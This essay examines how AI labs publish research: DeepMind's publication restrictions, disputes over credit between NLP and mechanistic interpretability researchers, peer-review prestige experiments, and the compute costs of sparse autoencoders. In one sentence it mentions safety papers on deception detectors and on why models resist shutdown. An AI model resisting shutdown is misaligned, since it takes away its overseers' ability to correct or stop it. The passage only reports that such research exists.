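All three companies decide what outsiders may see. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it quoted its charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". DeepMind's later restrictions had a more commercial purpose. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

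According to the report, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had begun waiting six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing its work on transformers today. Google researchers published that design, which underlies most modern language models, in 2017. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and wanted its teams to keep contributing to the wider research community, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

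It is unclear how much safety research these rules stopped. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such work can matter for safety because finding a model's weaknesses is a large part of making it safe.

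DeepMind's safety teams continued to publish. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists their papers and informal posts from that year, on subjects such as deception detectors and why models resist being shut down. But the list cannot show whether the company delayed or rejected other work. The commenter who suggested a new DeepMind blog, and who had helped with the MONA paper, mentioned "Google's internal publication restrictions" as a possible obstacle.

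The restrictions may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks hiring, on research and advanced engineering jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind's share of these hires was 49% in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder noted that DeepMind tightened its publication rules during the same period. However, current and former staff attributed departures from DeepMind mainly to rivals' pay and shares, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

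In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described a *Washington Post* report on a separate dispute, over DeepMind contracts that forbid staff to disparage the company. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion about the clause. Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts for new hires (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). The clause covers criticism of the company, not research papers, but it could discourage a scientist from telling outsiders that DeepMind had blocked publication of a result.

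In October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI and Anthropic had also sought significant control over publications by the outside groups that test their models, because the companies were worried about trade secrets. Such agreements could give a company a say over research it did not write.

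## Did the lab posts overlook earlier academic work?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer systems that handle human language, were looking inside neural networks years before Anthropic started its thread, and some of them accused the newcomers of rediscovering their work. "Mechanistic?" gives the fullest account of the dispute, but Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote it, belong to the older field. They published it in 2024 at that field's workshop, BlackboxNLP, and one of the critics they quote, Yonatan Belinkov, helped edit the proceedings. They did discuss it with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who were on the other side of the dispute.

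### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. Two are technical and describe what the researchers did. The other two are cultural and depend on which community or field the research belongs to.

The answer for the same research can depend on which meaning is used. Suppose NLP researchers remove attention heads from a model and find that its grammar gets worse, while members of a safety forum list the texts that activate a feature but do not test whether the feature affects the model's output.

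| Meaning | What counts | The NLP researchers' study | The forum members' study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes | Yes |

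The narrow cultural meaning annoyed researchers in the older field most. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Nanda's popular 2022 guide did little to change this impression, since it distinguished the newer field by its culture and "research taste".

The guide also classified activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in models, but classified that paper as non-mechanistic. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two academic groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

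### How two communities formed

NLP researchers were publishing studies of grammar in neural networks by 2016. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that papers at ICML 2020 were over three times as likely to cite the main vision conference as to cite any ACL conference. Researchers usually interpreted image networks with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the network's answer. Several studies had found these maps unreliable.

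Olah has said he chose "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from saliency maps. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who disliked the maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a word that would persuade such skeptics to take a second look.

This is a good defense of the word as Olah first used it, because studying circuits was new in computer vision. The defense became weaker in 2021, when Olah and his colleagues turned to language models, whose neurons and attention heads NLP researchers were already studying. The community later adopted some of the gradient-based methods behind saliency maps, so the original contrast also became less clear.

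The newcomers and the academics also rarely met. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work outside academic venues, and they may have assumed that academics who stayed off their forums were not interested. Many academics did not know this community existed. New researchers were unlikely to notice the gap because popular guides often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

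### Three charges of rediscovery

Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". NLP researchers had used probes since at least 2016 to learn what linguistic information a network's activations contain. By 2019 they knew that a probe could score well without showing much about the model. They responded by using better baselines, limiting the probe's complexity, and removing the information to see whether the model's behavior changed.

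The basic method was therefore old, and so were the warnings about it, many of which also applied to sparse autoencoders.

The charge of overlooking earlier work fits Anthropic's early research less well. In its 2021 paper on transformer circuits, the team discussed probing and explained that it had chosen a different approach. The newcomers also contributed their own technique, the logit lens, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist posted in 2020. It applies a model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare this with academic probes that reflect the model's own processing, but the example they cite is from 2022, two years after the logit lens.

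The second charge is that the posts overlooked earlier work on neurons and attention heads. Between 2017 and 2020, NLP researchers linked individual neurons to sentiment, grammar, bias and particular sequences of tokens, and many checked their findings by intervening in the network. In 2019, other groups linked attention heads to grammar, and one of them provided causal evidence. Academics were also debating whether attention patterns explain a model's behavior at all.

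Anthropic's 2021 paper cited much of this research, including the criticism of attention patterns, and referred readers to a review for the rest because it could not cover the literature adequately. The paper distinguished itself from the earlier work by its goal, which was to explain a model's computation from end to end rather than describe where its heads attend. It also acknowledged that most of its mathematical observations were not new.

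Anthropic's work on induction heads was nevertheless a real advance. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that earlier researchers had described individual heads with predictable patterns, whereas Anthropic explained how pairs of heads work together. But induction heads do not meet the strictest definition of "mechanistic", which some causality researchers now favor, because they explain only part of the path from input to output.

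The third charge, about sparse coding, has the closest precedents. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, usually the same list wherever the word appears. Several groups had broken word vectors into sparse, more understandable parts, and in 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues did it with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to BERT, a language model. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, written while Anthropic's public results were still limited to toy models, the blogger credwood called Yun's paper the most promising work in the area.

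Anthropic's 2023 paper on autoencoders acknowledged earlier work, citing Subramanian, Yun and several others. It noted that Yun's dictionary had no more features than the model had dimensions. In the newer papers, researchers used larger dictionaries, and superposition gave them a reason to do so. They also tested features by changing them inside a working model, which gave much stronger evidence that the features affected the model's output than a list of related words could.

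Sharkey (2025), who co-wrote the other 2023 autoencoder paper, said in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that sparse dictionary learning was "already a well known method" in computational neuroscience, and traced it to 1996. Neuroscientists had also described neurons that respond to several unrelated things, perhaps as early as 1998. Sharkey thought knowing this literature better might have saved interpretability researchers some time, though not "a huge amount".

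In 2023, the NLP researcher Shauli Ravfogel complained that many claims in a post involving an autoencoder had appeared before, and suspected that many of the findings did not need the autoencoder. Probing results from 2025 make that suspicion more plausible. But the suspicion concerns whether the new method was worth using, which is separate from whether its inventors had read the literature.

### What the newcomers' defenders say

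The newcomers brought people and money. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked researchers who had not yet started a PhD what excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in research grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe, despite their complaints, credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular.

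Filan (2023) interviewed Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, about his series of blog posts on interpretability. One post argued that safety researchers had caused confusion by writing about "polysemanticity" and "superposition" when other researchers already studied similar problems as "entanglement". Others defended working on the same problem separately.

Several readers agreed that the safety community was insular. One replied that research groups often use different names for the same idea, and that their slightly different perspectives can be useful. The reader added that academics always grumble about missing citations, and that a convincing case would identify a result that someone had presented as new but that was already in an earlier paper. Casper answered that the separate vocabularies had led to confusion and redundant work, not just missing citations.

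The reader's standard is fair for an accusation of false novelty, and most of the complaints do not meet it. They usually show that an earlier group asked the same question or used a similar method, not that it got the same result. But researchers who overlook earlier work can also waste time repeating known mistakes. A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* made this argument, pointing out that the new field had distanced itself from older methods of explanation and then run into the same weaknesses. The commenter called the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders "unsurprising".

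### How far the fields have merged

Mechanistic researchers started submitting more of their work to conferences in 2023. Nanda, for instance, spent considerable effort rewriting one project in more academic language, hoping to interest university researchers. Nanda also helped organize the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2024, along with academics such as Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, whose work came out of the NLP tradition.

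A year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out a shared research program in a peer-reviewed journal. Sharkey's co-authors included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from Harvard and MIT, and Casper, who had criticized the field's insularity two years earlier.

The two research communities remain more separate than their vocabulary. In 2024, Calderon and Reichart still listed probing and mechanistic interpretability as separate approaches, and placed sparse autoencoders under mechanistic interpretability. By late 2025, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka reported that researchers often classified probing as mechanistic too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explicitly counts earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision as mechanistic interpretability. Lamsiyah and colleagues used both "mechanistic interpretability"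 and "NLP" in the title of their 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Some people on the safety forums now call the original goal of reverse engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, because the plain term has become so broad.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led to a productive dialogue. Saphra and Wiegreffe were less optimistic in 2024, warning that the shared name could hide a division that still caused duplicate research. The newcomers preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops to NLP venues. ACL's restrictions on preprints had been one deterrent, but ACL had dropped them by 2024.

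### Who made authors credit earlier work?

Self-publication probably weakened the pressure to credit earlier work, and the clearest examples come from informal posts. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum, a method that tests an explanation of a model by replacing activations that should not matter if the explanation is correct. When a reader later asked about closely related work by Geiger and colleagues, a co-author replied that the team had known it well but had forgotten to cite it. The co-author hoped to fix this in the arXiv version.

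Something similar happened to Cunningham and colleagues in 2023. A reader of their forum post listed several papers on sparse networks and pointed out that the group's paper seemed to have no section on related work. Most of the citations in its introduction were to other safety teams. One author, who had searched the literature on sparse coding but knew almost none of the listed papers, admitted to "a big hole in my knowledge" and promised to add more background. In both cases a reader did what a peer reviewer would normally do, but only after the work was public.

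Anthropic's long papers generally did better, although Casper found an exception. A 2022 paper presented a way to make neurons more understandable by having those in the same layer compete. Casper objected that it hardly discussed earlier uses of such competition, including a form of it in AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012.

However, peer review only helps if the reviewers know the earlier work. Casper made a similar complaint about Olah's 2017 article on visualizing features, which had appeared in Distill, a peer-reviewed journal. Belinkov's best-known complaint was about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others at universities and nonprofits, rather than a lab post. The paper ignored some five years of research. Reviewers at general machine learning conferences could easily have missed such omissions, since many of them did not follow NLP. Belinkov invited mechanistic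 researchers to submit their work to BlackboxNLP and the ACL conferences instead, where the reviewers were more likely to have written the papers that newcomers had overlooked.

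## Does a famous lab's name do the work of peer review?

Readers of a new lab post usually have no reviews to go by, but they can see which lab published it. A famous name might attract more readers, make them judge the work more favorably than the same work by somebody else, or lead them to accept the results without checking. Only the last would replace peer review. The best evidence on the effect of names comes from peer review experiments in which organizers showed authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others.

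### Who gets read

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers at ICML 2021 whether they had already seen their assigned papers outside of reviewing. They received 7,594 answers about 1,934 submissions that were on arXiv. Reviewers had seen the paper in 10.9% of cases when an author came from one of the ten institutions with the most papers at the previous ICML, and in 7.2% otherwise. At a smaller conference on economics and computation, the figures were 21.9% and 18.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

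So reviewers were slightly more likely to have seen a paper if it came from a prestigious institution, but most had not seen it either way. Rastogi and colleagues accounted for how long each paper had been online, but they noted that top institutions might also work on more popular topics, so the name may not explain the whole difference.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) provides better evidence that names attract interest. Reviewers for WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, "bid" for the papers they want to review. The organizers randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups and showed the authors' names to only one group. Reviewers who saw names bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and their bids modestly favored top companies and universities. A top company's name multiplied the odds of a bid by 1.17,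 and a top university's by 1.13. Famous authors had no clear advantage at the bidding stage.

An individual's fame made more difference in *Nobel and novice*, an experiment by Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022). A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review one paper. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Vernon Smith, who had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics, and 28.5% agreed when it named Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. When it named nobody, 30.7% agreed, so Inoua's name did not clearly discourage people from reviewing the paper.

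### The same work under different names

Tomkins and colleagues also compared the two groups' reviews at WSDM. Almost all of the 500 papers had two reviewers who knew the authors' names and two who didn't. They used the blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers were more likely to recommend acceptance than that quality would predict.

They were, for three kinds of paper:

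| Who was among the authors | Papers | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | If the chance was 30%, it becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 47% |
| A famous author, with at least 3 earlier WSDM papers and 100 papers in all | 81 | 1.63 | 41% |
| Someone from one of the world's top 50 computer science universities | 135 | 1.58 | 40% |

The company effect was as large as that of raising a paper's quality score by 0.92 standard deviations, enough to move an average paper into roughly the top fifth. Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google, one of the four companies that benefited. The two groups of reviewers gave similar scores on average, so names seem to have changed which papers reviewers liked without making them more generous overall.

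This is the closest experiment to the case of AI labs because it measured the effect of a company's name. But its estimate of each paper's quality was rough, because it came from two blind reviewers, whose scores correlated at only 0.38. If papers from top companies were better in ways those reviewers missed, the estimated effect of the name would include that difference. Reviewers who saw names may also have bid for papers by people whose work they already liked. Even they received the papers themselves without names on them, though, which may have weakened the effect. The experiment ended before the discussions and final decisions, so it cannot show how many papers were accepted because of a company's name.

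Huber and colleagues avoided having to estimate quality by using a single paper, which Smith and Inoua had written together. Both worked at the same institute, so its prestige could not explain any difference. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look it up. The main comparison used 313 reports from people who had accepted an invitation that named no author and only then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

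| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

These are very large differences for identical text. They also matter for publication, because this journal eventually published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision in earlier years.

Smith is an extreme case, however. He had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42, and the experiment covered one paper in one field. Its most careful comparison also leaves out the effect of seeing the author's name before agreeing to review, as people often do in real reviewing. Those who agreed to review the paper knowing Inoua had written it were milder than those who found out later. With this effect included, Smith's advantage remained, and Inoua still did worse than an anonymous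 author, but Inoua's difference was no longer statistically significant.

Most of the older experiments that Tomkins and colleagues summarize also found that reviewers favored famous authors. In one, an orthopedics journal sent out a made-up study under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favorable. Across the experiments that Tomkins and colleagues combined, famous authors had a larger average advantage than at WSDM.

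A famous experiment by Peters and Ceci is weaker than it looks because it had no comparison group. They resubmitted 12 papers by prestigious authors to the journals that had already published them, using invented names and institutions. The journals detected three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. Nobody can tell how many rejections were due to the unfamiliar names and how many to the luck of getting different reviewers.

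In a trial at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. Authors from the top and bottom institutions did about equally well under both systems, while those from institutions in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. So a more prestigious institution does not always give its authors a larger advantage.

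### When reviewers can find out anyway

Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML hide authors' names to prevent this kind of bias, but they also allow preprints. In an anonymous survey by Rastogi and colleagues, 36% of the ICML reviewers who answered said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing, as did 42% of respondents at the economics conference. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to take part, so the true share could be higher.

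If such searches helped famous institutions a great deal, an institution's rank should correlate more strongly with acceptance for papers that reviewers could find online. At ICML, the correlation was 0.11 for papers on arXiv and 0.16 for the rest. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because authors chose whether to post, but it does not suggest that preprints gave prestigious institutions an extra advantage.

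Prestigious authors may still prefer to be recognized. *Nudging Science Towards Fairer Evaluations* examines IOP Publishing's policy of encouraging, but not requiring, authors to remove their names from submissions to its physics journals. Among 156,015 submissions to 57 journals, those with more highly cited first authors were less likely to be anonymous.

### How consistent is peer review?

The peer review that a lab's name might replace is itself partly a matter of luck. NeurIPS measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they had run as chairs in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, described the second, from 2021.

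| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Both committees rejected most papers, so they could have agreed on many of them by chance. In 2021, each accepted about 22.7%. If they had chosen papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. They actually disagreed on 23%, which is clearly better than chance but far from zero.

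Some of the disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated borderline decisions as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But the committees were especially inconsistent about the best papers. One committee picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, with only three papers on both lists. In 24 cases, every member of one committee wanted to accept a paper and every member of the other wanted to reject it.

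Consistency is also weak evidence that the committees chose well. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received. Among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognizing poor papers than good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

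Citations would be an unfair way to compare this record with a lab name's, though. If a famous name attracts readers, it will probably attract some citations too, and the name will then seem to predict quality when it partly caused the citations.

More recent estimates differ on whether peer review is getting worse. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee. The simulated committee would have reached a different decision on 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend over time. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it somewhat overestimated how consistent committees were.

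Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, were more pessimistic. They used the scores reviewers gave before any discussion with authors or each other, and defined a good paper as one that would rank highly if many people reviewed it. In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and 25% at the conference planned for 2027. If new reviewers repeated the 2027 process, only 47% of the accepted papers would get in again, compared with 32% if acceptance were random.

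These results conflict less than they seem to, because Huang used scores from after discussion, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no clear trend in those scores through 2025. Discussion makes reviewers of the same paper agree more, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion hardly brought the committees closer together.

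Much of the expected decline at ICLR comes from how the conference handled its growth. It reviewed 40,458 papers for 2027, more than twice as many as the year before, and gave each one fewer reviews, with scores on a coarser scale. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round took reviewers 188 working years. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit (2026)* reports similar pressure at NeurIPS, which received 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than in 2025. As reviewing becomes less informative, readers have more reason to look for other signs of quality, including the author's employer.

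AI reviewers could make decisions more consistent. *APRES (2026)* describes an AI system that rates papers. Two runs of the same model disagreed less about which papers to accept than human committees did. But Cortes and Lawrence had already noted that a committee could be perfectly consistent by accepting the papers with the most references. An AI that favored famous institutions could be just as consistent, and its bias would be harder to escape by resubmitting.

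### When a name counts as proof

In Huber and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw Smith's name rated the paper higher on all six detailed questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. They had the whole paper and could have checked these things, so their ratings are some of the clearest evidence that people treat a name as proof. Huber and colleagues suggest a "halo effect", in which a good impression of the author improves people's opinion of everything else.

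But even with Smith's name on the paper, about four in five reviewers asked for changes or recommended rejection. At WSDM, reviewers who knew who the authors were wrote reviews about as long as the others, averaging 2,073 characters against 2,061. Length is a crude measure of effort, but it gives no sign that reviewers tried less hard when they saw a familiar name.

Reviewers may also have reasons to trust some names more than others. At ICML, papers from higher-ranked institutions were somewhat more likely to be accepted even when they were not on arXiv, which would have made it harder for reviewers to identify who wrote them. This suggests that an institution's name is some guide to the quality of its papers. But the correlation was only 0.16, so the name is a poor guide to any single paper.

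A reader who trusts a paper because NeurIPS accepted it is also relying on a name, although people outside the lab could have rejected the paper. Cortes and Lawrence warned against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky decision can make a large difference.

Interpretability research offers mixed evidence on whether a famous lab's name substitutes for peer review. Many readers drew a broader conclusion about induction heads than Anthropic's evidence supported, apparently because they trusted the lab's name, but the idea was also easy to test. Sparse autoencoders faced critical tests even though three big labs backed them, and Cunningham's group won recognition without a big company's name.

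### What publication counts leave out

A July 2026 study found that scientific attention is spread unevenly among AI companies. John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford University, and his colleagues looked at all 317 private AI companies that were worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers and preprints with a company employee as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role. *Science* reported the results in an article that the blog Roughly Daily reprinted.

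The researchers found 2,077 publications, 1,389 peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half the companies had no publications. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%.

The study does not show that OpenAI's share of citations comes from its famous name. Many of the other companies sell products and may do little research worth publishing. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* that AI companies have learned they often gain little from disclosing technical advances. OpenAI's share is also measured only against citations to these companies, not to AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind would not be in the comparison because it belongs to a publicly traded company.

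The study also missed much of what AI labs publish. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that it did not track blog posts and technical reports outside the usual scientific channels. These include *Towards Monosemanticity* and OpenAI's GPT-2 report. A company could therefore greatly influence a field and still look unproductive in this kind of count.

Adding those posts would measure influence better, but it would not show what caused that influence. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire some of the best researchers and give them models that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also puts great effort into diagrams and explanations, and both companies can publicize a result to a large audience. Any of these advantages could bring in readers and citations even if nobody cared about the company's name. They could also explain why the big labs receive far more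 citations than universities in counts of safety research.

Individual researchers' reputations also make it harder to tell how much a lab's name matters. According to the *Science* article, OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees, but only eight had written five or more of the publications in the study. Some readers may follow those eight rather than the company, and would read their work wherever they were employed.

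### An experiment on lab posts

The experiments on peer review suggest that a famous name can improve people's opinion of a paper, but they did not test lab posts. A reviewer has to read the paper and give a verdict, while someone who sees a lab post can ignore it, cite it after reading the summary, or spend a month trying to reproduce its results. A better experiment would change only the name on a post and record which of these things readers do.

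Researchers could start with a few dozen unpublished studies, some by big labs and some by universities. All would use open-weight models, because results from inside Claude or GPT would reveal the company. A designer would put every study into the same web format, with diagrams and code of the same quality. The researchers would then show each study to some readers under a famous lab's name, to others under a little-known university's name, and to a third group with no name.

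Researchers could measure attention by giving readers a list of titles and lab names and recording which studies they opened. They could measure judgment by assigning studies to readers at random and asking them to rate the evidence. Random assignment would prevent readers who choose a study for its lab's name from distorting the ratings.

To test whether readers treat a famous lab's name as proof, the organizers could also put a serious error, such as an unfair baseline or a coding mistake, into some of the studies and see how often readers found it. If readers checked less carefully and missed more errors when a study carried the famous name, they would be using the name as a substitute for checking. The organizers would need the real authors' permission and would have to tell readers the truth afterwards, before anyone cited a false result.

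Finding enough readers would be a problem. With the usual statistical power, an experiment would need about 55 readers per group to detect a difference as large as the one between Smith's name and no name. Detecting a drop in rejections from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 per group if each person judged one study. Mechanistic interpretability has so few full-time specialists that the organizers would probably have to ask each one to judge several studies or include researchers from neighboring fields. They would also have to exclude anyone who recognized a study from a talk or an early draft, and there could be many such people in a community this small.

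A lab could run a simpler version on its own. It could randomly choose half of a large set of short research notes and publish them on a neutral site, without the company's name for the first six months. The rest would appear on the company's website as usual. The lab would release code in the same way for both groups and give neither extra publicity. If the branded notes led to many more outside experiments during those months, the likely reason would be the company's name or its website's existing audience. To separate these effects, the lab would also have to send both sets of notes to the same readers.

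## How much did access to frontier models and computing power matter?

AI companies can run experiments that nobody else can, which may explain their influence better than their reputations do. They have the models, the computing power to study them, and engineers to make the experiments work.

Paying customers of Claude or GPT see the text the model writes, but not its weights or activations. So only Anthropic could look for features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and its paper left out the model's size and the units on some plots. Templeton and colleagues gave safety and competition as the reasons. OpenAI let anyone browse the features it had found in GPT-4, but Gao and colleagues released working autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, whose weights were already public.

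Computing power and engineering matter even for a model that anyone can download. According to *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the company's researchers, the mathematics of a sparse autoencoder stays fairly simple as models grow, and the main difficulty is the engineering.

### What a sparse autoencoder costs

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a free collection of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, gave enough detail to estimate what one of them cost. Take a dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, trained on 8 billion tokens:

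1. Run the model on the text and save the layer's activations. At DeepMind's precision, they take up about 100 TiB, enough to fill six 20-terabyte hard drives.
2. Train the autoencoder on batches of 4,096 tokens. That makes about 1.95 million batches, and eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed one every 45 milliseconds, so training takes about 24 hours.
3. Train it again with other settings, since it is hard to know in advance how sparse the features should be.

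A university group could afford this. A single Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, is rated about as fast as those eight older chips. A dictionary of 16,384 features trained on 4 billion tokens would need half the storage and a sixteenth of the computation, which would take about an hour and a half at the same efficiency. The group could avoid storing activations by producing them during training, but would then have to rerun the language model for every new autoencoder. DeepMind's team estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as producing them again.

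The whole collection is another matter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and an autoencoder has about two parameters for every combination of a feature and a dimension. The Gemma layer has 3,584 dimensions, so one dictionary takes about

6 × (2 × 131,072 × 3,584) × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 6 × 10²² operations, over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. That is enough to train about 1,400 such dictionaries, which would take the same eight chips nearly four years. The team also stored about 20 PiB of activations. These resources let it cover every layer of two models, whereas most earlier work on modern models had covered a single layer.

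A model's size alone does not put it out of reach. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described an autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company reports in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* that it collected activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer, which took up about 33 TB after compression. This is less than in the Gemma example because storage depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layer, not on the size of the whole model. One machine with eight GPUs, the chips that most AI research runs on, processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that rate the job would take about 60 hours, but ten such machines did it in six.

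That comes to 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. But Goodfire's engineers had first modified the software that runs the model so that it could copy activations out without slowing down. They estimated that a simpler approach would have taken the same ten machines closer to a week, or about $40,000 at the same price. A group without such engineers therefore needs far more computing power for the same result.

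Training OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 on DeepMind's eight chips would take very roughly 640 times as long as the Gemma example, or nearly two years. It had 128 times as many features and trained on five times as many tokens, and training time grows with the product of the two. GPT-4's layers are probably wider, which would lengthen the training, while more efficient software would shorten it.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
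|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to download | Free to download | Only inside OpenAI | Only inside Anthropic and its partners |
| Features in the dictionary | 131,072 | Not reported | 16 million | Up to 34 million |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 3 billion | 40 billion | Not reported |
| Storage for one layer | About 100 TiB | About 33 TB, compressed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Could a university group do it? | Yes | Yes, with skilled engineers | No | No |

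A large grant might have paid for the computation on GPT-4 but could not have bought the model's weights. Computing power limits the companies too. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in all of Claude 3 Sonnet's layers would take much more computation than training the model had.

### The divide between companies and universities

Researchers were worried about unequal computing power before any of this work on language models. Ahmed and Wahed (*The De-democratization of AI*, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology companies and the top 50 universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. They attributed the widening gap between these institutions and other universities to differences in computing power.

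With Neil Thompson of MIT, they extended the argument in *Science* in 2023. Eastwood reports in *Study*, a summary for MIT, that industry was producing 96% of the largest AI models and that its models averaged 29 times the size of academic ones. About 70% of people with a PhD in AI were taking jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier.

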